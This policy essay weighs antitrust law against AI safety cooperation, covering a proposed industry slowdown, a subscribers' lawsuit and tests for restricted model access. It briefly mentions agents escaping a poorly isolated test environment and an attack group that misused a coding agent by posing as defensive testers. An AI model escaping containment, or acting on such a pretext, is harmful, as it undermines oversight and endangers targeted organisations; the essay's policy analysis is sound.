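### How a joint limit could protect the leaders

The table would describe a price-fixing cartel equally well if "slows down" were replaced by "keeps its price high". Every member of a cartel gains if all of them hold back, and each is tempted to cheat. A laboratory's wish for an agreement is therefore no evidence that its product is dangerous. The important difference is where the extra profit comes from. A cartel takes it from customers, whereas a genuine safety agreement gets at least some of it by avoiding accidents.

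Customers could still end up paying for a safety agreement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that the leading laboratories spend enormous sums on training because they are racing one another. If they all slowed down, they could spend less without fear of being overtaken.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes admitting evaluators from the other steps of the plan. Anthropic took on a burden by admitting them, which makes its promise credible. The other steps would bind its competitors too. A companion article, Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), applies the theory of raising rivals' costs. A company gains a competitive advantage from a burden it accepted voluntarily only if the state then imposes the same burden on others.

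Whether a limit would hurt challengers depends on whether it caps capability itself or how fast capability can grow. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and gains 10 points a year, while a challenger scores 80 and gains 15. Without a limit, the challenger catches up in four years. A ceiling of 110 would stop the leader after one year, and the challenger would catch up a year later. But if nobody could gain more than 5 points a year, the challenger would stay 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasted.

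The speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei's November essay proposes might not protect incumbents. If the leading companies' models are the only ones good enough to do much AI research, the limit would mainly slow those companies. An outsider would need to see the actual rule before concluding that it protects them.

Fixed costs are more likely to hurt small developers. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of annual revenue of $65 billion. The same bill would be 40% of revenue for a challenger with $500 million a year. Evaluating a smaller laboratory should cost less, but probably not the 130 times less needed to make the bill an equal share of revenue.

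Il Foglio also asks whether anyone needs a global agreement to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test environment. It suggests certified containment, quick reporting of incidents and full liability for negligent releases instead. Those measures would address much of what went wrong in July without limiting anyone's progress. They would do less about AI that improves itself faster than people can check it. Outsiders have to rely more on forecasts to judge that danger. Amodei, for example, warns that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio complains that he doesn't explain how he arrived at that forecast.

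### What officials and experts said

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, collects his remark and three other responses. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety cooperation and said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting".

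Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws are enough to deal with dangerous or defective products and that AI is not exempt from them.

Officials said that companies may already share information about threats and test models together. But Amodei wanted the waiver so that laboratories could discuss limits on how fast they develop AI, and none of the four officials said that such limits would be legal. Their answer that "no exemption is needed" therefore amounts to refusing an exemption for a slowdown.

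The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published its survey of antitrust experts on 17 November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber chose the panel, so the survey is better evidence of the range of expert arguments than of how common each view is.

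### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, to slow development, and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs object only to an agreement among the companies. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for rules.

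Proving an agreement may be difficult. Four executives said publicly that slowing down was a good idea, but their reported statements set no date, limit or penalty. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees asked for government support, which the plaintiffs say they accept. The private safety talks Lehane described could matter more, depending on what the companies said in them.

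If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, the companies would be in serious legal trouble. Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a bare agreement to slow development as a limit on output, which is illegal per se, and that a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful. The engineers' case supports this conclusion. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, still describes the lawsuit as new.

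### The European analysis

Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, finds a gap in European safety law. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce risks and report incidents, but it generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. An accident like July's could therefore fall outside the Act.

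That gap strengthens the case for cooperation, but Article 101 of the EU treaty still applies. Huijts thinks companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they structure the talks carefully and don't make it harder for others to enter the market or grow. An agreement that restricted innovation or disadvantaged new entrants would be much riskier. Four market leaders that agreed on a common speed of AI development would struggle to qualify for the treaty's exemption, which doesn't cover agreements that let firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

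### Sharing a flaw and agreeing a release date

If one laboratory discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, it can tell its competitors how the jailbreak works so that each can repair its own safeguards. Customers get safer products, and every company still decides what to release, when, and at what price. But if the same companies agree that nobody will release a new model before March, each gives up its own decision about when to release, which competition would normally force it to make well.

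A conversation about safety flaws can easily lead to one about release schedules. A laboratory that reports a flaw might add that the repair will delay its next model by six weeks. Its competitors don't need to know about the delay to protect their users, but they could respond by relaxing their own schedules. Announcing the delay publicly, as Anthropic did in November, still informs competitors, but at least it informs customers too.

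Amodei's proposed checkpoints fall between the two. If a model must pass a safety test before release, a laboratory that finds a faster way to pass can release sooner, so companies still compete, partly on safety. A fixed date gives them no such incentive. But a test that always takes three months delays everyone by three months, and a test that only the largest laboratories can afford keeps others out. A court would need to know who wrote the test and how a newcomer could take it.

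### What each legal instrument covers

Companies and officials have discussed several ways to permit cooperation. They differ in what they allow and in who would notice an abuse.

| Instrument | Conduct it covers | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Sharing technical information about threats and defences | The Justice Department and FTC, which can still sue |
| Business review letter | A particular plan that companies describe in advance | The Justice Department, which can still sue later |
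| Standard setting | Common tests and technical requirements | The standards body, then the courts if someone sues |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress lists | Whoever the statute names, if anyone |
| Direct regulation | Duties that the law imposes on each developer | A public agency, sometimes with outside auditors |

In their 2014 statement, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers information such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not prices, output or business plans. The Mondaq article describes it as a useful model for sharing information about flaws in AI systems, but questions whether it settles anything about release timing or the pace of development. The statement would cover a jailbreak report fairly well, but not the March date.

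Laboratories could request a business review letter for a harder case, such as a shared checkpoint. They would describe the test, and the Justice Department could ask whether small developers could pass it and when the arrangement would end. Courts may find the letter persuasive, but it would not stop subscribers or a state from suing.

The agencies may also offer general guidance. By July they were revising their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors judge companies' compliance programmes. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes no protection for laboratories that slow down together.

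A standards body could write the tests publicly and let small developers take part, but the largest companies could gain control of it because they can afford to send the most people to its meetings. Unlike an exemption, standard setting lets an excluded developer challenge the result in court.

Congress could give the firmest protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As reported, it covers only information sharing, not the joint limits on development that Amodei's plan most needs. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The bill's contents were still unsettled in November, when lawmakers were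 pushing to add chip export controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Regulation without an exemption

If a law requires every frontier developer to meet the same conditions, developers can comply without agreeing with one another, so they need no antitrust exemption to do so. Amodei wrote in September that regulation would be the most effective method because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate. His November principles would require risk assessments before training and let the government block a model's training, internal use or release. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents them as a minimum for effective legislation.

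The FRONTIER Act is milder. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would make frontier developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. None of these duties directly limits how fast a laboratory may improve its models. In September the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Democratic-controlled Congress begins in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

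Regulation removes the need for a private agreement, but large companies can still shape the rules. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the administration was considering in July an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could draw on the laboratories' expertise. But if laboratory employees decided which competitors could train a model, it would have the same conflict of interest as North Carolina's dental board, whose dentists ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth.

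## The tests, applied to every case

The cases suggest eight questions to ask about any safety restriction. One is whether the people who decide stand to gain, as laboratory employees might if they ran a regulator. Outsiders can ask all eight while the restriction is still in force, though each needs different evidence.

1. *Is the danger specific, and has anyone independent shown it?* The best evidence is a published test by someone who neither sells the product nor competes with it, such as AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. A warning should also name the harmful skill and the people likely to use it, because a general worry about powerful AI could justify restricting almost anything.

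2. *Does the restriction reduce the danger, given what is available elsewhere?* Testers can find out by giving competing models the same tasks at about the same time, including models that anyone can download.

3. *Do the exclusions match the danger?* This requires comparing those who got in with those who didn't, such as the academics and the generic companies that wanted Actelion's drug.

4. *Would a less restrictive measure do?* A trial of the narrower measure is the best evidence. Failing that, whoever imposed the restriction should be able to say which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

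5. *Are the criteria and reasons public, and can a rejected applicant appeal?* This is the easiest question to answer. An outsider looks for published conditions, written refusals and a reviewer who did not make the original decision.

6. *Do those who decide gain from the decision?* The evidence includes who owns what, which products compete, and how much revenue a refusal gives up. A gain does not prove pretext, but it is a reason to want stronger evidence of the danger.

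7. *May insiders use the head start commercially?* Contracts would settle this, but partners' marketing also helps. Zafran (2026), a security company, announced on 3 June that Anthropic had selected it for early access to Mythos-class capabilities. Cymulate, another security company, tells customers that its place in Anthropic's verification programme improves its work for them. Both may well protect their customers better as a result, but a competitor without access can't make the same claim.

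8. *When does the restriction end?* A date is clearest. A condition also works if outsiders can tell when the developer has met it.

The tests measure different things, so counting how many a restriction passes would be a mistake. If the danger isn't real, or the restriction does nothing to reduce it, a fair appeals process can't make the restriction worthwhile. If the danger is real and the restriction helps, how much restriction is justified depends on whether the exclusions match the danger, whether narrower alternatives exist and whether there is an end date. The tests on public criteria, the deciders' interests and commercial use mostly show how far to trust insiders' claims about the danger.

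### The cases compared

In the table, "pass" means the answer points to stewardship, "fail" means it points to gatekeeping, "partly" means it is mixed, and "unknown" means the public record has no answer. Glasswing has two rows because Anthropic changed its rules so much.

| Case | Danger shown | Reduces danger | Exclusions match | Nothing narrower | Public criteria and appeal | Deciders don't gain | Commercial use limited | Clear end |
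|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing at launch, April 2026 | Pass | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Fail | Partly | Unknown | Partly |
| Anthropic's verification programme, December 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Pass | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Federal trusted-partner list | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fail | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Withheld weights of the newest models | Pass | Pass | Partly | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
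| Joint pacing, as proposed | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Fail | No head start | Unknown |
| Meltdown and Spectre embargo | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Partly | Pass |
| Ban on outside telephone equipment | Partly | Pass | Fail | Fail | Partly | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refusal of drug samples after FDA review | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partly | Fail | Fail | Fail |
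| Doctors' boycott of chiropractors | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Unknown | Partly | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Several of these verdicts are close. It's hard to say how much Glasswing reduced the danger, because another developer soon had a model with similar cyber capabilities to Mythos Preview. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an AISI evaluation published on 30 April, about three weeks after the launch. The second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and completed the 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Withholding one model achieves little if attackers can use the other freely, but it still helps if the second developer also blocks dangerous requests.

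The answer also depends on the attacker. The paper's system succeeded in all nine trials with assistance and in none of the nine without it. Setting up that assistance took months of skilled work, so restricting the strongest models may still hold back people who lack those skills. The paper argues in response that policy is mainly aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the skills, and that others can copy the setup once somebody publishes it.

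Open models changed the evidence again within weeks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of the open model Kimi K3, published on 23 July. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. In August, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview had. Different testers ran the two evaluations, so the comparison is rough, but a restriction that passed this test in July could have come close to failing it in August.

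I have no firm answer on whether something narrower would have done in April.

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. Fable, released a week later, had blunt safeguards, but they suggest that a narrower measure was possible by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the work that would show whether it was possible in April.

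The evidence of danger was better in April than it was for some later models. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico report, says the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, but AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The delay may have protected some American systems, but it also kept out AISI, whose test results had made Anthropic's April warning credible.

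The evidence on Anthropic's interests is mixed. It sells a scanning service that competes with some applicants' products, and several Glasswing partners own its shares. But most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, can't yet join the verification programme because, Anthropic says, Bedrock doesn't support the human review of safety warnings that the programme normally requires. Anthropic would be unlikely to leave that obstacle in place if it were set on favouring Amazon, one of its largest shareholders.

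The programme only partly passes the test on appeals. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. On commercial use, Anthropic aims to decide within about a week on services whose customers see only finished work and on defensive products whose customers can't direct the model.

The federal list has more unknowns than any other case. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts roughly 100 approved organisations and finds no published criteria for joining them. According to Bot Mutiny, Protect Democracy specifically requested the documents that identify the trusted partners. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government released nothing, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September. The secret rules may contain sensible limits, so the unknowns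 are not failures. But the government holds the evidence and could easily publish some of it, so withholding it should count somewhat against the government.

The list only partly passes the test on interests. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers. The agency has no product to protect, but it may want to exploit some of the flaws that wider access would help others repair.

The verdict on withheld weights applies only to models that no open model can match, so it no longer clearly covers Opus 4.6. GPT-2 would do better than today's models on the end-date test, because OpenAI finished releasing it within nine months.

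Joint pacing has a mixed result on the danger test because the July attack did happen, but the threat from self-improving AI is still mostly a forecast. Even the attack is weak evidence for a slowdown if, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue, it happened mostly because people disabled safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment.

Among the older cases, the Meltdown embargo passes the test on interests because the chip makers also sold chips to the small cloud companies they left out. The telephone ban passes the test on reducing danger because it kept equipment that could electrocute line workers off the network, though it also excluded a plastic cup that posed no such danger. The doctors' boycott is rated "unknown" on the test of narrower measures because the AMA offered no evidence about such measures.

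### How long a restriction should last

Suppose that giving a few partners exclusive use of a model prevents 30 units of harm in the first month, 15 in the second and 5 in the third. The benefit falls because defenders fix the worst flaws first and other models catch up. Exclusivity also does 10 units of harm to competition each month. These figures are invented, and a unit could be a million dollars.

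| Month | Harm averted | Cost to competition | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

Exclusivity is justified for two months but not for a third. The net benefit is 25 after two months and 20 after three, so the third month makes things worse. Each month has to be judged by what it adds, so a developer can't justify the third by pointing out that three months together avert harm worth 50 and cost only 30.

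In practice, nobody knows the first figures when the restriction begins. Suppose there is a probability p that the danger is as large as the table shows, and otherwise it is only a fifth as large. The expected harm averted in a month is then

p × H + (1 − p) × H/5,

where H is that month's figure in the table. For the first month this exceeds the cost of 10 if p is more than 1/6, or about 17%. For the second month p must be more than 7/12, or about 58%. The third month fails even if p is 100%.

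At even odds, the expected figures are 18, 9 and 3. The restriction is now worth having for one month instead of two, with a net benefit of 8. A developer who is only fairly confident of a danger can therefore justify a short restriction but not a long one.

If an outside tester can establish during the first month how large the danger is, the developer can extend the restriction for a second month only if the danger is large. There is a 50% chance of that, and the second month would then bring a net benefit of 5, so the expected total rises from 8 to 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5. A one-month restriction with a review is better here than a fixed restriction of one or two months.

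Irreversible releases need one more adjustment, because a developer that has published the weights can't withhold them a month later. It has to consider both months of waiting together. Suppose waiting averts harm worth only 8 in the first month, perhaps because attackers need a few weeks to learn the model, and a reliable 15 in the second. If each month of waiting costs 10, the first loses 2 on its own, but the two together avert harm worth 23 and cost 20, so waiting is still worthwhile.

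The harm to competition may also change over time. A security firm might survive one month without the model but lose a yearly contract in the second, so the second month would do much more harm than the first.

Nobody has measured these quantities for Glasswing, but known events suggest when to review it. These included GLM-5.3's release in August and the start of December, the earliest that Anthropic had expected many other developers to catch up.

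### How the tests can mislead

Published criteria can help attackers, but The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that officials could reveal who conducts a review and how long it takes without revealing the tests. De Mooy points out that for decades export rules specified the encryption strength that required a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The five senators who wrote in August suggested something similar, asking for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff).

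Publishing the criteria for users carries a different risk, because an impostor can learn from them what to forge. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Such a group could also register a company and wait a year to qualify. Anthropic partly guards against this by preferring evidence it can check with a public registry or a certifying body, and by normally keeping records of what approved users do. It is therefore reasonable to publish the criteria, but not exactly which behaviour triggers an investigation.

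A published threshold can also miss dangerous models. De Mooy notes that some rules cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing, often 10²⁶ operations. Developers can know this figure in advance, but they can stay just below it or improve a model after its main training with little extra computing. She would use computing only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

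A developer can follow its own rules and still favour some applicants. It could publish fair conditions, then answer its best customers in two days and a small competitor in two months, by which time the small firm would have lost most of the benefit. Figures for approvals, refusals and waiting times would expose this, especially if the developer broke them down by size of firm and by whether the applicant competes with it. Anthropic admits that its Red Team reviews are running late, but it does not say how the delays are distributed.

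The audits promised in the White House accord would not detect favouritism either, because they concern how models behave. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Demanding proof before allowing any restriction can be the most damaging mistake. In the duration example, the first month of restriction is the most valuable, but it's also when independent testers know the least, so waiting for their results would mean losing that month. A developer should therefore be able to begin a short restriction on its own evidence, but need independent evidence to renew it. The evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a few weeks' delay would mostly cost outsiders some sales, and release could do permanent harm, weaker evidence is enough to justify the delay. Repeated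 short restrictions would need a stricter standard, or a developer could renew them forever.

### Proposals for access rules

Many published proposals respond to the secrecy of the current arrangements. RUSI wants laboratories and governments to agree on a common set of access types, and to publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do to qualify. Since formal standards take time, it suggests agreeing on minimum disclosures first. These measures would satisfy much of the test on public criteria, although RUSI raises the question of recourse for rejected applicants without proposing a specific appeal process. It also recommends least privilege, or giving users only the access their task requires, which helps match exclusions to the danger.

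RUSI's "time-bound access" limits how long approved users keep their access, not how long everyone else has to wait. RUSI also lists the Frontier Model Forum among the bodies that could develop shared standards. Leading developers founded the forum, so it would pass the test on who gains only if outsiders were in charge of access decisions.

De Mooy deals with the end date more directly. She would set a maximum period for a government review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. A developer that disagreed would get a written explanation and could appeal to another authority. Her proposal passes the tests on public criteria and on an end date for government review. Automatic release is risky if the review of a dangerous model runs late, and Congress left a similar default out of the CREATES Act. But under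 her plan officials could still stop the release if they justified their decision.

Neither proposal requires anyone to check whether a competing model can already do what the restricted model does, and neither limits what partners may sell. To assess marginal risk, a reviewer could run the same tests on the best open model whenever a developer asked to renew a restriction. Openwall's restrictions on using early warnings would be a good starting point for limiting sales.

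*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) focuses more on matching access to danger. It would give people access to the most capable systems according to their legitimate need, their organisation's responsibility and the consequences of misuse. Developers would host the systems, check users' identities, keep logs and be able to revoke access. The exclusions would probably fit the danger better than those under Anthropic's original criterion, which favoured large organisations. But "legitimate need" leaves a lot of room for judgement, and a developer could easily judge a competitor's need too small. The proposal also sets a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, which would treat incumbents and newcomers alike, at least in principle.

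Allies want guaranteed access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers negotiate it, so that a government can't cut off their hospitals and utilities without notice. A guarantee between two governments would address exclusions based on nationality, but it might still leave out small companies in both countries.

Other proposals would change who decides. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses an international oversight committee modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The committee could satisfy the test on deciders' interests if no country or company controlled it. The paper rates its chances as poor while governments are competing over AI, and even a willing committee might not agree on a model before it became obsolete.

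Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* calls for research capacity outside both the industry and the intelligence agencies. It argues that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is too open to industry influence, however rigorous its tests. A publicly funded body of this kind would be a good source of independent evidence on the danger and on marginal risk. It would still depend on laboratories to grant access to unreleased models unless a law required them to.

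RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) also addresses that problem, matching different kinds of access with the security risks they create, such as theft or manipulation of a model. The framework covers only independent researchers and evaluation companies working on closed models. It could therefore help outsiders confirm a danger safely, but it wasn't designed to decide which security firms should be able to use a model in their work.

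Laboratories have begun to admit outside evaluators, on terms that only partly satisfy the test of independence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the conditions for Apollo Research, one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may report the refusal.

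That last condition is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing. Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Both laboratories also choose their own evaluators, who may therefore be lenient even if nobody edits their reports.

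These evaluators study models, but a laboratory could also let them compare a sample of accepted and rejected applications for access, with the applicants' names removed. They could then check whether similarly qualified firms got the same answer and waited equally long, and whether competitors did worse than customers.
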